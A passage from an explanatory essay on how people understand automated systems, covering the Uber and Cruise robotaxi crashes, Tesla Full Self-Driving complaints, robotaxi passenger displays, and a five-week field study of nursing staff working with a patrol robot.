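Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent hard braking for false alarms, and the operator got no signal when it began. An alarm at that moment would probably have come too late for a human anyway. The distance a car needs to stop is roughly its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration. At 19.3 metres per second, and with the strongest braking that police thought possible on that road, this gives:

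19.3² / (2 × 9.0) ≈ 21 metres

The car was then about 22 metres from the point of impact. If it had braked immediately at full force, it might just have stopped in time. A driver who took a second to react would have had about three metres left to brake.

The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. A tablet in the car showed its route and movement, but even a detailed display of the software's classifications wouldn't have helped someone who wasn't looking at it.

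An earlier alarm might have helped. The car, a Volvo, had its own collision warning and automatic brakes, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, the warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. The brakes alone avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 versions of her movements, and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so they may be too favourable. Still, a warning with no explanation would probably have protected her better than a detailed explanation. Uber could also have sounded an alarm whenever its system kept changing its classification of an object, but operators might have learned to ignore frequent alarms.

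The crash is weak evidence that a better mental model would have saved Herzberg. The NTSB concluded that the operator's knowledge of the system was not a factor. It blamed her distraction on automation complacency, the tendency to pay less attention to a machine that usually works. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and could have been watching her phone even if she had understood the software perfectly. The most useful warning for operators would have been that the software didn't account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, so that they knew when to be especially careful.

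The log was far more useful to the investigators. It recorded how the software classified Herzberg, and the EU's minimum list of recorded data doesn't include such classifications. Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake hard even when braking can't prevent the crash. Uber told investigators that, by its own estimate, the revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019).

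The investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. Eight months before the report came out, prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled over, dragging her about six metres underneath it. She survived with serious injuries. Engineers who examined the crash for Cruise's own inquiry found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car was supposed to move out of traffic after a side impact.

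A display in the car could not have prevented this, because the car had no driver to read it and started moving again almost immediately. The car needed better crash detection, or a rule to stay stopped until someone had checked underneath it.

Cruise then gave regulators a misleading account of the crash. The next day, its employees showed them a video without mentioning that the car had dragged the woman, although many people at the company already knew. Connection problems may have kept some regulators from seeing the whole video. Cruise's first written report to the federal road-safety agency also left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. In January 2024, a law firm hired by Cruise blamed poor leadership and bad judgement rather than a plan to deceive. That November, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false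 report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

The recordings showed what the car had done, but the regulators relied on people with a stake in what the regulators learned. Even an accurate log is not enough for transparency if the company decides which parts to mention. Crash-reporting rules for companies would work better if regulators could also get the original recordings directly.

### What drivers and passengers see today

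In October 2025 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, which a human driver has to supervise. The agency's opening document lists complaints that cars drove through red lights. Some drivers reported that the system failed to detect or display the correct state of the light, and some reported that it gave no warning of what it was about to do. The agency had not yet tested these allegations.

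The two complaints call for different displays. If the light is red but the screen shows green, the display reveals the software's mistake, and an attentive driver can brake. If the screen correctly shows red but the car drives on, the display also needs to show what the car plans to do.

Robotaxi passengers usually can't take over the driving. Waymo describes a screen that shows the route and nearby vehicles and pedestrians, with short messages about what the car is doing. Zoox's touchscreens show the journey and let passengers control things such as music and temperature. Neither company appears to have published a test of what passengers learn from these screens about how the car makes decisions.

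A display like Waymo's could even strengthen a mistake like Ana's, because her screen would show the children as the car slowed. Researchers could ask regular passengers what the car would do in unfamiliar situations and compare their answers with those of people who had taken the same rides with the screen off.

### Confidence and knowledge over five weeks

Investigations show that mistaken beliefs about machines can contribute to deaths, and they sometimes show how those beliefs arise. The clearest example is the officer at the Patriot battalion. But investigators study cases that went wrong, so they can't tell how often such beliefs cause no harm, or how often a display prevents an accident. Although Volvo could simulate how its brakes would have responded, nobody can rerun the Patriot incident with a different screen to see whether the crew would have acted differently.

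Field studies can follow people whether or not anything goes wrong. In *Dynamics of Mental Models*, Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025) studied 31 nurses and nursing assistants who worked with a robot in a rehabilitation unit for five weeks. The robot patrolled patients' rooms and sent alerts to the staff's phones if it found someone on the floor, a patient standing alone or a door that should have been open. After some alerts, staff could press a button for an explanation.

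The staff answered the same six multiple-choice questions before and after a tutorial and then each week, and rated how well they understood each topic. The researchers put both measures on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the averages for the 19 people tested both before and after the tutorial:

| Topic | Tested understanding | Felt understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Explained in the tutorial | 0.13 → 0.42 | 0.14 → 0.53 |
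| Not explained in the tutorial | 0.24 → 0.30 | 0.16 → 0.41 |

On topics that the tutorial left out, people felt they understood the robot much better afterwards, but their test scores did not rise significantly. Each question had five options, so guessing would have produced an average score of about 0.20.

Working alongside the robot for longer didn't clearly improve people's knowledge. On topics they could have learned about, people who had worked with it for at least a month scored 0.37, compared with 0.30 for those with up to a week's experience. The groups differed more in felt understanding (0.58 versus 0.36), but neither difference was statistically significant.

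People who spent more hours logged in to the robot's app felt that they understood the robot better, even on topics they had had no way to learn about (a correlation of 0.30). On those topics, they did worse on the test (−0.40). On topics they could have learned about, their scores were hardly any better (0.10, not significant).

One question was how the robot recognised a closed door. It classed a door as closed when it couldn't find a way into the room, so a trolley blocking an open doorway would presumably also set off an alert. A nurse who thought the robot recognised the door itself could work with it for weeks without noticing her mistake, because the alerts would usually be right. Gebellí and colleagues think wrong beliefs persisted because the robot gave people too little feedback to correct them.

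An average of only 15 people answered each round of the study's questions, and some comparisons depend on just two questions. The researchers treated repeated answers from the same people as independent, which makes the correlations look more certain than they are. People chose how much to use the app, so using it may not have caused their confidence. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much the explanations helped.

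Even so, the results are a reason to doubt that experience alone will teach people when a machine is likely to fail. Wood's dog handler learns when the dog is likely to fail from knowing it for a long time, but the nursing staff seem to have become more confident without learning much.
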